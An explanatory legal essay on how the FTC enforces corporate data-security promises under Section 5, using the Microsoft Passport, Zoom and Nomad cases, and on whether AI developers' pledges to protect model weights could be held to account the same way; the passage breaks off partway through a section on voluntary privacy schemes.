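# FTC enforcement of corporate data-security promises as a model for AI developers' security claims

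## The FTC's power over security promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law against most kinds of business, and its data-security work is part of that role. No federal statute sets a data-security standard for American companies in general. The FTC has filled part of that gap with Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a short and very general provision. By June 2024, it had brought 47 cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices, according to *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024).

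Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now make security promises too. In published policies on severe risks from their models, several commit to stronger protection as a model becomes more dangerous. The FTC's record of enforcing security promises made by retailers, hotels and social networks is one possible template for holding AI developers to theirs.

The FTC can investigate almost any business that affects commerce, except banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers. The Act also defines a corporation as an organisation that does business for its own profit or that of its members, which excludes pure charities. Mondaq (2026) reported that three of the agency's five commissioner seats were empty in February 2026. The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's power to remove commissioners.

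### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Deception and unfairness are separate violations with separate tests, and the FTC can charge a company with either or both.

In a memo on its own powers, the FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. A representation is anything a company says or implies to its audience about its product or conduct, and it is material if it is likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. Suppose an online backup service advertises that it encrypts every customer's files but stores them unencrypted. That is deceptive even if no one steals a file, because the claim is likely to mislead customers who choose the service for its encryption, and the definition does not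 separately require harm.

A company's security practice can be unfair even if the company makes no claim about security. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For example, a web shop might say nothing about security and keep its customers' card numbers on a server that still has the factory password. If thieves copy the numbers and run up charges, the shop's conduct meets all three conditions because the customers lost money, they could not have inspected the server before they paid, and a better password would have cost the shop almost nothing.

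The two tests require different evidence. To prove deception, the FTC has to compare what the company said with what it did. To prove unfairness, it can ignore what the company said, but it has to show that consumers were injured or were likely to be.

### The course of a case

An FTC investigation usually begins out of public view. In consumer protection matters, staff compel evidence through a civil investigative demand, a civil subpoena that can require existing documents, testimony, physical objects and written answers to questions. The FTC has sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Written answers matter in a security case because much of what investigators need to know, such as who had access to a system or when the company learned of a flaw, may not be in any existing document. A company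 can petition to narrow or cancel the demand, and the full Commission decides. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC can also order companies to file special reports under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. It has used this power for industry-wide studies and can publish some of its findings. A company that ignores an order and then a notice of default owes a daily penalty after a thirty-day grace period.

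When the Commission has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it may issue a complaint that sets out the charges. The company can contest the charges before an administrative law judge, then appeal to the full Commission, and after that to a federal court of appeals. Or it can settle by signing a consent agreement, without admitting liability, and giving up its right to have a court review the order. The FTC normally puts the agreement out for thirty days of public comment before it decides whether to make the order final.

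The resulting consent order binds the company to stated duties, usually for 20 years in data-security cases. The FTC can then point to a specific duty in a document the company signed, instead of having to argue that the company's conduct was deceptive or unfair.

If the company breaks the order, it is liable for a civil penalty for each violation. The FTC cannot impose the fine itself. A federal district court sets the amount and can also issue injunctions that compel the company to act. The maximum has been $53,088 per violation since January 2025 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Federal agencies normally raise their penalties every year for inflation, but the Federal Maritime Commission (2026), in a notice about its own penalties, cited White House budget office guidance to keep the 2025 amounts because 2026 had no cost-of-living adjustment.

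The size of a penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If the court counts a false statement as one violation, the exposure is $53,088, which is trivial for a large company. A thousand violations would expose the company to about $53 million.

### Why a first violation usually brings no fine

Section 5 bans deceptive and unfair practices but sets no fine for a first offence. *What can you buy for $51,744* (the title gives an earlier year's maximum penalty), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that the FTC cannot normally get civil penalties just because an advertisement was deceptive, but it can if the advertiser has violated an FTC rule or a consent order.

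The rule route requires a trade regulation rule, in which the FTC specifies in advance which practices are unfair or deceptive. A company that breaks such a rule owes civil penalties if it knew, or should have known under the circumstances, that the rule prohibited its conduct. Writing these rules is slow because the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and must offer informal hearings with some cross-examination.

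If the Commission has decided in a litigated case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, it can also seek penalties from other companies that later do the same thing with actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful. The FTC usually proves that knowledge by showing that it sent the company a copy or synopsis of its decision. Consent orders do not qualify because the parties settle before anyone decides the case. The FTC therefore cannot send an AI developer its past security settlements and then seek penalties on this basis if the developer ignores them.

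Until 2021 the FTC could obtain money in a first case, although not as a fine. Section 13(b) of the Act lets the agency seek an injunction directly in federal court, and for years most courts that considered the issue also let it seek repayment for consumers in the same suit. That agreement ended in 2019, when one federal appeals court reversed its earlier position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

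The Supreme Court ruled in April 2021 that Section 13(b) does not allow the FTC to recover money. The FTC had sued Scott Tucker and his companies over deceptive payday loans, and a district court had ordered them to pay $1.27 billion in restitution (money returned to victims) and disgorgement (profits surrendered). The Court reversed unanimously. According to the official summary in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the justices read "permanent injunction" to mean an order about future conduct, not a payment for past conduct. They also noted that a separate provision, Section 19, allows money for consumers under certain conditions, which Congress would have had little reason to impose if Section 13(b) already provided the same money without them.

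The remaining route, through Section 19, is longer. The FTC must first win a final administrative order and wait for any appeals to end. Then it must sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". A company that knowingly lied about its encryption could meet that description, but one that was merely careless with its passwords might well not, and carelessness is the more common security failing.

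Companies can still agree to pay as part of a settlement. Two months after the ruling, the medical director of a firm that had sold false COVID-19 treatments agreed to a settlement with the FTC that included $103,420 for refunds, according to Mondaq. But the agency now has less leverage to negotiate such payments. In an ordinary first case over a security promise, the company can expect an order governing its future conduct, some legal bills and some bad press.

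### Model weights and what theft means

AI developers most need to protect their models' weights, the many numerical values that training adjusts until a model performs well. The research organisation RAND (2024) published the standard study of how to protect them and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to the study, the thief needs only computing power to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at the time, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a skilled person might infer from the weights. *From Principles to Rules (2024)*, a paper on regulating frontier AI, makes the same point about cost and adds that stolen weights can let malicious actors bypass a model's protections.

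Those protections depend heavily on the developer keeping sole possession of the model. Customers normally reach a commercial model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy on other machines faces none of these controls, and can retrain the copy to remove any safeguards the developer trained into it.

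A bank can cancel a stolen card and a user can change a stolen password, but a developer can neither recover nor disable a stolen copy of its model's weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. All of this applies only to models whose weights the developer keeps private, because guarding its own copy serves no purpose once it has published the weights.

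### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from national security agencies, AI companies and the wider security industry, and catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system at each level should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker categories and renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish protecting weights from protecting research ideas.

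| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, such as those of hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
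| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The levels are cumulative, and each step up costs much more than the last. SL2 is mostly good industry practice, applied without gaps. SL3 requires a developer to restrict access to the weights and protect them with two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 eight, along with a network that connects to the outside world only for production use and under strict limits. The top two levels address state attackers, meaning hacking or espionage operations that a government runs or backs. The leading states can each run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind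 that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that defines SL5.

RAND also makes weaker claims for its highest security levels. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the relevant attacks, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts disagreed sharply about these levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presented its lists of measures as a guide for security teams and said outright that they were not a compliance regime.

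In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at that time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is a first draft of requirements meant to make the level attainable by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A developer that claimed full SL5 protection today would be claiming a level of security that the draft still describes as a goal.

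### The question in three parts

The FTC's enforcement methods can work for promises about model weights only if the law covers those promises. Section 5 protects consumers, but developers often make security commitments in long policy documents that few customers read, and the people whom a stolen model might hurt may never have bought anything from the company.

Someone also has to find the violations. Shoppers can notice strange charges when their card data is stolen, but a developer may not notice that a spy has copied a file, because the original is still there. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If the same is true of attacks on AI developers, a false security promise could go undetected for years.

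The FTC mostly imposes financial penalties only after a second failure, when an order is already in place. But a thief needs to succeed only once, and the developer cannot undo the loss. Fines therefore can do little to prevent such a theft. The remedies' value for security would depend mostly on the duties in a first order and on whether companies under such orders have in fact become harder to break into.

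## When a false statement about security is deceptive

The FTC still uses a test for deception that it set out in an October 1983 letter to a House committee. No single document had defined deceptive practices before then, so the FTC (1983) reviewed its past cases and identified three elements they shared: a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumers it misleads must be acting reasonably, and it must be material to their choices.

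The FTC does not have to show that the claim deceived a customer. It considers the advertisement or transaction as a whole, but an accurate footnote may not correct a false headline because many people read only the headline.

A company isn't liable for every foolish reading of its words. The FTC's example, taken from a 1963 case, is that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker can still sell it under that name. But a reading can be reasonable even if most customers don't share it. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. For instance, it judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

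The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies are unlikely to advertise something they think customers don't care about. It usually presumes the same of claims about safety or a product's central characteristics. For other claims, it may need evidence, such as a consumer survey or a higher price for the product with the advertised feature. Once the FTC has shown that a claim is material, it has also shown that injury is likely, because customers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the false claim.

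The FTC added that it would look closely before bringing a case over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge. Sellers have little reason to lie about such products because they depend on repeat customers. That restraint hardly applies to security, because a customer can't see how a company encrypts a call or stores a password, and might use a badly protected service for years without noticing.

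### Express claims, implied claims, omissions and puffery

An express claim states a fact outright. For example, the videoconferencing company Zoom told customers that it protected their meetings with 256-bit encryption, which anyone who knew how the system worked could check.

When a security claim is implied, the FTC asks how a reasonable customer would understand the words. Microsoft advertised that "powerful online security technology" protected accounts on Passport, its sign-in service. Microsoft named no particular safeguard in that phrase, but the FTC took it to mean that the company used reasonable and appropriate measures to protect customers' information.

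An omission is deceptive when it makes what the company did say misleading. In 2018 Zoom told Mac users that an update would fix minor bugs. According to the FTC, it did not adequately tell them that the update would also install a web server that bypassed a security prompt in the Safari browser and stayed on the computer after they deleted Zoom. Companies do not have to disclose everything a customer might like to know. A firm that says nothing about its security has probably not deceived anyone by omission, although its practices may still be unfair.

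Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. A company's statement that it "takes security seriously" is probably close to puffery. The FTC's complaint against Zoom quoted the company making that claim, but each deception charge concerned something more specific.

The defence that a claim is mere sales talk has limits. The FTC once rejected it for a television antenna that the seller called an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made other grossly exaggerated claims in the same advertising more believable. Zoom wrote in a 2015 blog post that its use of "AES 256 encryption" made it "impossible for a hacker" to get anything but a garbled transmission. Even readers who discounted "impossible" as sales talk had no reason to doubt the type and strength of encryption that Zoom named.

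A company cannot protect itself by adding "we believe" to a claim. The FTC can act on an opinion if the company does not honestly hold it, or if customers reasonably take it as a statement of fact. It also treats an objective claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for making it, a rule known as substantiation.

### Microsoft Passport: no breach and no proof of intent

Microsoft's Passport let people sign in to many websites with one name and password, and a companion service, Passport Wallet, stored their card numbers for online shopping. Consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained about the services in July 2001. Microsoft agreed to settle with the FTC in August 2002.

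The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002) alleged that Microsoft had promised a high level of security without reasonable procedures to back it up. Microsoft allegedly lacked adequate procedures to prevent and detect break-ins, monitor the system for weaknesses, and keep the records needed for a security audit. The FTC did not allege that anyone had broken in, and Next TV's *Microsoft settles with FTC* reported that the agency had found no breach, only the possibility of one. When the FTC (2002) announced the settlement, its chairman, Timothy Muris, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act."

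The charge about Passport Wallet shows that the FTC can treat a security claim as deceptive without proving that the product was unsafe. Microsoft had advertised that shoppers could make "safer" purchases with the Wallet. According to the FTC, most of them got identical security by typing their card number into the same shop's site. The claim would have been false even if the Wallet were perfectly secure, because Microsoft advertised an advantage that most customers did not receive.

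Microsoft responded that it had always believed its security measures were reasonable and appropriate. That belief did not prevent the charge, because intent is not one of the three elements in the 1983 letter. Proof of intent can still help the FTC. If a company intended its words to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that customers who read them that way were reasonable and infers that the claim was material.

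Microsoft settled without admitting a violation, so no court decided whether the advertisements implied what the FTC said they did. The same is true of Zoom and of most of the FTC's security cases. These settlements show what the agency will charge and what companies will agree to, but they are only indirect evidence of what a judge would accept.

### Zoom's encryption claim

Zoom had about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million by April 2020, as the pandemic moved work, school and medical appointments online. In November 2020, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the company. The accompanying complaint, *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc.*, charged Zoom with several misstatements, most importantly about "end-to-end" encryption.

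Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most online services encrypt data on its way to their servers, where the company can unscramble it. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation have the keys. The company that carries a call therefore cannot listen to it, and neither can a hacker who breaks into the company's servers or a government that orders the company to hand over the call.

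Since at least June 2016, Zoom had told users that it offered end-to-end encryption. It made the claim on its website, in security guides and in a guide for healthcare customers, and repeated it to customers who wrote in to ask about security. Users who moved the cursor over a green padlock during a meeting saw the words "Zoom is using an end to end encrypted connection."

According to the FTC, Zoom's claim to offer end-to-end encryption was false for nearly all of its service. The exception was Connecter, which ran meetings on the customer's own servers. For other meetings, Zoom's servers, some of them in China, held keys that would have let the company access what was said. The claim would have been false even if Zoom had never used the keys to listen to anyone, because end-to-end encryption is supposed to remove the need to trust the company.

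Zoom's statement about the strength of its encryption was also wrong. It claimed to use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method, with a 256-bit key. Citizen Lab's *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (April 3, 2020) reported that all participants in a meeting shared a single 128-bit key. A 256-bit key has 2^128 times as many possible values as a 128-bit key. The report also found that Zoom's system had sent meeting keys to China.

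They also found a weakness in how Zoom applied the encryption. AES scrambles data in small blocks, and Zoom used it in a mode called ECB, in which identical blocks produce identical scrambled blocks. Patterns in the original therefore survive, which is why cryptographers advise against ECB. The FTC also identified the 128-bit key and ECB mode in its complaint, but based the charge on the key length, which Zoom had advertised.

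A 128-bit key is far too long for anyone to guess by trying every possibility. The FTC noted that the National Security Agency accepted 128-bit AES for information classified as secret and reserved 256-bit AES for top secret material. Zoom's misstatement about key length may therefore have exposed few users to practical danger. The FTC could still charge Zoom with deception, since the deception test does not set a minimum level of protection.

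### Why the claim mattered to customers

The promise of end-to-end encryption was presumed material because it was an express claim, and Zoom's own marketing was further evidence that it mattered to customers. In a January 2017 blog post, Zoom cited customer feedback that "end-to-end AES 256 bit encryption" was important to businesses and named the encryption as one reason for its growth. Zoom also told healthcare providers that the encryption would help them comply with federal rules on patient data. People used Zoom for therapy sessions and Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, where they had reason to care who could listen.

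Zoom had about 600,000 paying customers in July 2019, and about 88 percent of them were small firms with ten or fewer employees. The FTC did not treat these customers as experts who should have discovered the truth for themselves.

The FTC had taken the same approach in 2016, when it charged Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sells office software to dental practices, with misleading customers about how the software encrypted patient data. The patients whose records were at stake had not chosen the software. A dentist may understand the duty to protect patient records but know nothing about encryption algorithms, so a false claim about the algorithm can mislead a reasonable dentist. The case suggests that Section 5 can cover a security claim even when the company makes it to other businesses.

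Zoom apologised in April 2020, seven months before the settlement. In a blog post, its chief product officer acknowledged a "discrepancy" between the commonly accepted definition of end-to-end encryption and Zoom's own use of the term, but said the company had never intended to deceive its customers. As with Microsoft, good faith would not have been a defence under the FTC's test.

### An order without a fine

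The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* summarises the complaint's five counts. Two concerned the encryption of meetings. Another concerned recordings, which Zoom had promised to store encrypted once a meeting ended but allegedly kept unencrypted for up to 60 days. The other two concerned the web server that Zoom had installed on 3.8 million Macs. The FTC called the installation unfair and the failure to disclose it deceptive. No count required proof that an outsider had listened to a call.

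Under the final order, the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Zoom must not misrepresent its security features or how well it protects personal information. It also had 60 days to set up a security programme with specific duties. Zoom must, for example:

- review new software for common flaws before release;
- scan its networks for vulnerabilities at least every quarter;
- fix serious flaws within 30 days or document why it has not;
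- hire outside experts to assess the programme every two years, for 20 years.

The order did not require Zoom to adopt end-to-end encryption. Zoom could comply by describing its weaker encryption accurately, as long as the rest of its programme met the order's standards. A remedy for deception can therefore correct only the description of a product and leave the product itself largely unchanged.

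Zoom paid nothing under the settlement. The FTC (2021) explained to a public commenter that it could not seek a fine because this was Zoom's first violation. Zoom's revenue in the first quarter of 2020 was $328.2 million, more than half of its revenue for all of 2019.

The Commission approved the Zoom order by three votes to two in January 2021, after receiving 12 public comments, according to the FTC. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) accused Zoom of exploiting the trust of millions of Americans. Chopra wanted the agency to stop responding to such conduct with "more paperwork", as quoted by the law firm Orrick (2021).

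The other dissenter, Slaughter (2021), argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* that the order did too little to ensure that people could trust Zoom with private conversations. She had objected in November that it imposed no direct privacy requirements, according to Law360's *FTC, Zoom Reach Deal To Settle Claims Over Security Failings*. Her point was that a company can have strong security and still fail to protect its users' privacy. For instance, it might keep hackers out of its recordings but misuse them itself. She also criticised the order for giving affected users no recourse.

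The three commissioners in the majority thought the new duties were sufficient. According to LexBlog's *FTC Announces Settlement with Zoom Regarding Data Security Practices* (2020), they said the settlement would ensure that Zoom prioritized privacy and security. Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, defended the settlement as immediate relief and noted that the FTC could seek significant penalties if Zoom broke the order. The FTC told critics who wanted money for users that many users had used the free service and would not be entitled to any. It thought securing broad protections was better while people relied so heavily on Zoom.

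The majority was right that it could not fine Zoom, but its answer on refunds is weaker. About 600,000 customers were paying for Zoom in mid-2019, and many had presumably relied on the encryption claim. The Supreme Court did not close the usual route to consumer refunds until April 2021, three months after the vote, so the FTC could have tried to recover some money. If Zoom had fought a lawsuit, that would have delayed the security duties, perhaps by years. The majority's preference for a quick order is defensible, but it let Zoom keep all the revenue it had earned while advertising encryption it did not provide.

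### "Security-first" as a promise

The FTC has also charged companies over much vaguer claims. Illusory Systems, a Utah company that trades as Nomad, advertised itself as "security-first". It operated a token bridge, a service for transferring cryptocurrency between separate networks. Hackers exploited a flaw in its code and took about $186 million, nearly everything the bridge held. Users lost more than $100 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Illusory Systems Over Allegations of Lax Security* (2025).

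The FTC alleged in December 2025 that Nomad had deployed the code despite a warning that its testing was inadequate. Nomad also allegedly failed to follow secure coding practices, had no proper process for handling vulnerability reports and had not adopted well-known technology that could have limited the losses. Nomad's poor preparation allegedly delayed its response once the theft began.

The FTC gave substance to the phrase "security-first", which sounds a lot like puffery, by listing basic precautions that Nomad had allegedly neglected. A company that really put security first would presumably have taken them. Nomad also claimed, more boldly, to use "every tool that protects users", according to the legal news site Regulatory Oversight. Taken literally, that claim is false if Nomad failed to use even one such tool.

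It is unclear how far the slogan alone could have supported the FTC's case. The FTC charged Nomad with unfair as well as deceptive practices, and the company settled before any judge considered whether "security-first" was a factual promise. The theft had also exposed Nomad's security weaknesses. If a company used the same slogan but had no known breach, the FTC would have to find the weaknesses itself and then persuade a court that customers took the slogan to mean there were no such weaknesses.

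The proposed order would require Nomad to set up a security programme and return recovered money to its users. These duties would last ten years instead of the usual twenty, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*. The order still needed final approval when the FTC published it, and the agency's Federal Register notice invited comments until January 20, 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has since approved it.

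### Why Zoom's claim was easy to disprove

To show that Microsoft and Nomad had misled customers, the FTC had to establish what security was reasonable and show that each company had not provided it. Companies can dispute both points. Microsoft said that much of its discussion with the FTC was about what counted as "reasonable" online security, and that the answer kept changing as technology did.

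Zoom had much less room to argue because it had named a technology with a fixed meaning. Encryption is end-to-end only if nobody outside the conversation has the keys. Zoom had used essentially that definition in a January 2019 white paper, writing that only authenticated participants with the key could decrypt a meeting. Its claim about key length was even simpler to check, because it advertised 256-bit keys but used 128-bit ones. The FTC could therefore disprove both claims by establishing who held the keys and how long they were, without deciding how secure a video call ought to be.

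## Whether AI developers' security pledges count as representations to consumers

To call an AI developer's claim about the security of its model weights deceptive, the FTC would have to show that the developer made the claim to consumers and that it was likely to affect what they chose or did. Zoom made its encryption claims to people choosing a video service, whereas AI developers write about the security of their weights mainly for regulators, researchers and one another.

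### What developers have claimed

Developers' claims range from descriptions of existing safeguards to promises about models that nobody has built yet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made all of the following kinds between them:

| Kind of statement | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | OpenAI takes a "defense-in-depth approach to protecting our model weights", with access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring | System card for GPT-5 (2025) |
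| Named standard, already met | Anthropic and OpenAI have passed SOC 2 audits | Pages for business customers |
| Named standard, as a target | Google DeepMind recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on how dangerous a model is | Frontier Safety Framework (2025) |
| Resistance to a class of attacker | Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 and 2025 versions) |
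| Future pledge | OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has set security standards to match | Preparedness Framework (2025) |
| General assurance | OpenAI is committed to protecting its customer data, models and products | Security page for customers |

A system card is a report the developer publishes at release on a model's tests and safeguards. SOC 2 is an auditing standard for the controls a company applies to its customers' data. A developer could pass a SOC 2 audit and still be an easy target for a spy trying to steal the model's weights, because the audit doesn't test defenses against that kind of attacker.

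The most specific claims about model weights appear in safety frameworks and system cards, which few customers open. On the pages that customers do read, the specific claims are mostly about customer data. OpenAI's general assurance does mention models on a page for customers, but it is so vague that a court might dismiss it as puffery.

A pledge can also become a claim about present fact once the developer says it has carried the pledge out. Anthropic's policy sets out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that the company applies as its models become more capable. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anyone with access to those systems could check whether the limits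 existed.

Testimony is usually less useful to the FTC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the government should secure the AI supply chain, including the models on the servers of companies like his own. This was policy advice and included no claim about how well Anthropic protected its weights, so the FTC had nothing to disprove.

### Commerce and consumers

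Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and developers would be very unlikely to escape it on that ground, because they sell subscriptions and model access nationwide and a system card accompanies a product they are putting on the market. The FTC can also act on claims made outside advertisements. It cited Zoom's blog posts and replies to customers in its case against the company, and it has brought many cases over privacy policies, which few people read.

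It is harder to show that a safety framework addresses consumers. Business customers can count as consumers, as the Henry Schein case suggested. A federal court in Illinois held in *FTC v. IFC Credit Corporation* (2008) that the Act's protection of consumers extended to small businesses and non-profit organisations. A hospital that pays for access to Claude is therefore a consumer, just as a student with a ChatGPT subscription is.

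For a security pledge to count as a representation to consumers, customers must be among the people the developer was addressing, at least indirectly. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the frameworks containing their pledges on the same websites where they sell their products, and anyone can read them. Both companies also use their reputation for careful development to attract business.

A securities case offers some support for defining the audience broadly. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over a security statement on its website. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but the SEC argued that it had also misled investors. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let that claim proceed, because investors could read the website too. The SEC dropped the suit in November 2025, before trial. Securities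 law has its own tests, so the ruling doesn't settle anything under Section 5, but it shows that a court may look beyond the audience a company had in mind when it published a security claim.

### Whether weight security affects a purchase

Materiality is the weakest part of the FTC's case. A stolen model still works just as well for paying customers, and their conversations may be safe, since the weights file doesn't contain them. An ordinary subscriber comparing two chatbots will look at price and quality, and perhaps at privacy. Few are likely to ask which company could better protect its model from a foreign intelligence agency.

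Some business customers have better reasons to care about weight security. A company can pay a developer to fine-tune a model, or train it further, on the company's own documents. The developer usually stores the resulting weights, which may reveal some of what was in those documents, so their theft could hurt the customer directly. A bank might also treat a developer's protection of its weights, its most valuable file, as a sign of how well it protects everything else, including the bank's records.

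The FTC presumes that express claims are material, which would initially help its case against a developer. But the presumption suits a sales brochure better than a safety framework, which a developer may publish to satisfy legislators or its own staff. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that no customer had ever mentioned the framework.

The developer's sales records would probably decide the matter. If its salespeople sent the framework to hospitals and banks, or buyers asked about theft of model weights in their security questionnaires, the FTC could show that the claim influenced purchases. Zoom gave the agency this kind of evidence when it wrote that customers valued its encryption. No comparable evidence about weight security is public.

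The FTC could instead argue that the false claim concerned the developer's general trustworthiness. Arizona has made a version of this argument against OpenAI. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, the state's attorney general alleges that the company misled the public into seeing it as a "responsible actor" and that people came to trust and rely on ChatGPT as a result. The theory could cover weight security, since responsible developers presumably guard their models. But it has no obvious limit, because almost any false statement can make a company look more responsible than it is. A court may therefore want evidence that the particular statement mattered.

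### Pledges that a developer can revise

A promise about the future can be a representation. The FTC has long treated a company's promise not to share customers' data as an enforceable claim. A developer that pledges to limit access to its model weights also implies that it has a real plan to do so.

Conditional pledges are harder to treat as representations to consumers. OpenAI's promise to halt development applies only once a model reaches a critical level of capability, and OpenAI decides when that has happened. Google DeepMind went further in its 2025 framework and warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, so a reader would have to ignore the text to take it as an unconditional promise.

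Anthropic reserves the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a February 2026 rewrite, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A customer who knew about this right could not reasonably have believed that the old policy would last forever, but could still believe that Anthropic was following the current version. Anthropic's right to change the policy later doesn't make a statement about its current safeguards true.

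The timing of a revision also matters. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. When Anthropic announced that it had met the standard, it was therefore claiming less than it would have been two weeks earlier. Anthropic published the change, which makes a deception charge difficult. A developer that made such a change without disclosing it and kept advertising the same label would be at much greater risk of one.

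The FTC has limited companies' ability to escape earlier promises by rewriting their policies. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. Gateway had revised its privacy policy to allow the rentals, and the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new terms to information collected under the old ones.

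Gateway's customers had already handed over their information and could not take it back, whereas someone who pays for a chatbot by the month can cancel when the developer weakens its security policy. The Gateway case would therefore help the FTC most where the customers are businesses on long contracts, and only if the promise had been one of their reasons for signing.

### Policy documents and the First Amendment

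A developer could also argue that its safety framework is political speech. The First Amendment strongly protects speech about public issues, even when the speaker is a company and some of what it says is wrong. It protects commercial speech less, and misleading commercial speech almost not at all. The FTC can therefore act against a misleading sales claim much more easily than against a mistaken statement in a policy debate.

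The Supreme Court applied a flexible test for commercial speech in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about a condom manufacturer's pamphlets. Some of the pamphlets discussed venereal disease and family planning, which were matters of public concern. The Court still treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to specific products, and the manufacturer had an economic motive for distributing them. It did not require all three features in every case.

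*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is a closer match for safety frameworks. Critics had accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in factories that made its shoes, and Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky sued, alleging that these statements were false. The California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, even though working conditions abroad were also a political issue, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely buyers.

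A system card would probably count as commercial speech because the developer publishes it to accompany a product and makes factual claims in it about its own practices. A safety framework often combines such claims with opinions about where AI is heading and what governments should do. The FTC could challenge a sentence about access controls in the framework without challenging the rest of the document.

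Nike's case produced no national rule because the US Supreme Court, after agreeing to review it and hearing arguments, dismissed the appeal in 2003 without deciding it. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wanted to reach a decision, thought Nike's speech probably deserved more protection because its commercial and political content was hard to separate. A developer would cite his opinion. The developer would have an even stronger defence for testimony to Congress, because the First Amendment also protects petitions to the government. Lying to Congress is a crime under a separate law, which the FTC doesn't enforce.

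### Privacy Shield and Google's industry code

The best precedents for treating safety pledges as representations come from voluntary privacy schemes. Under Privacy Shield, which began in 2016, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed its privacy principles. A company that publicly claimed to take part was making a factual statement about itself, and the FTC could charge it with deception if the statement was false.

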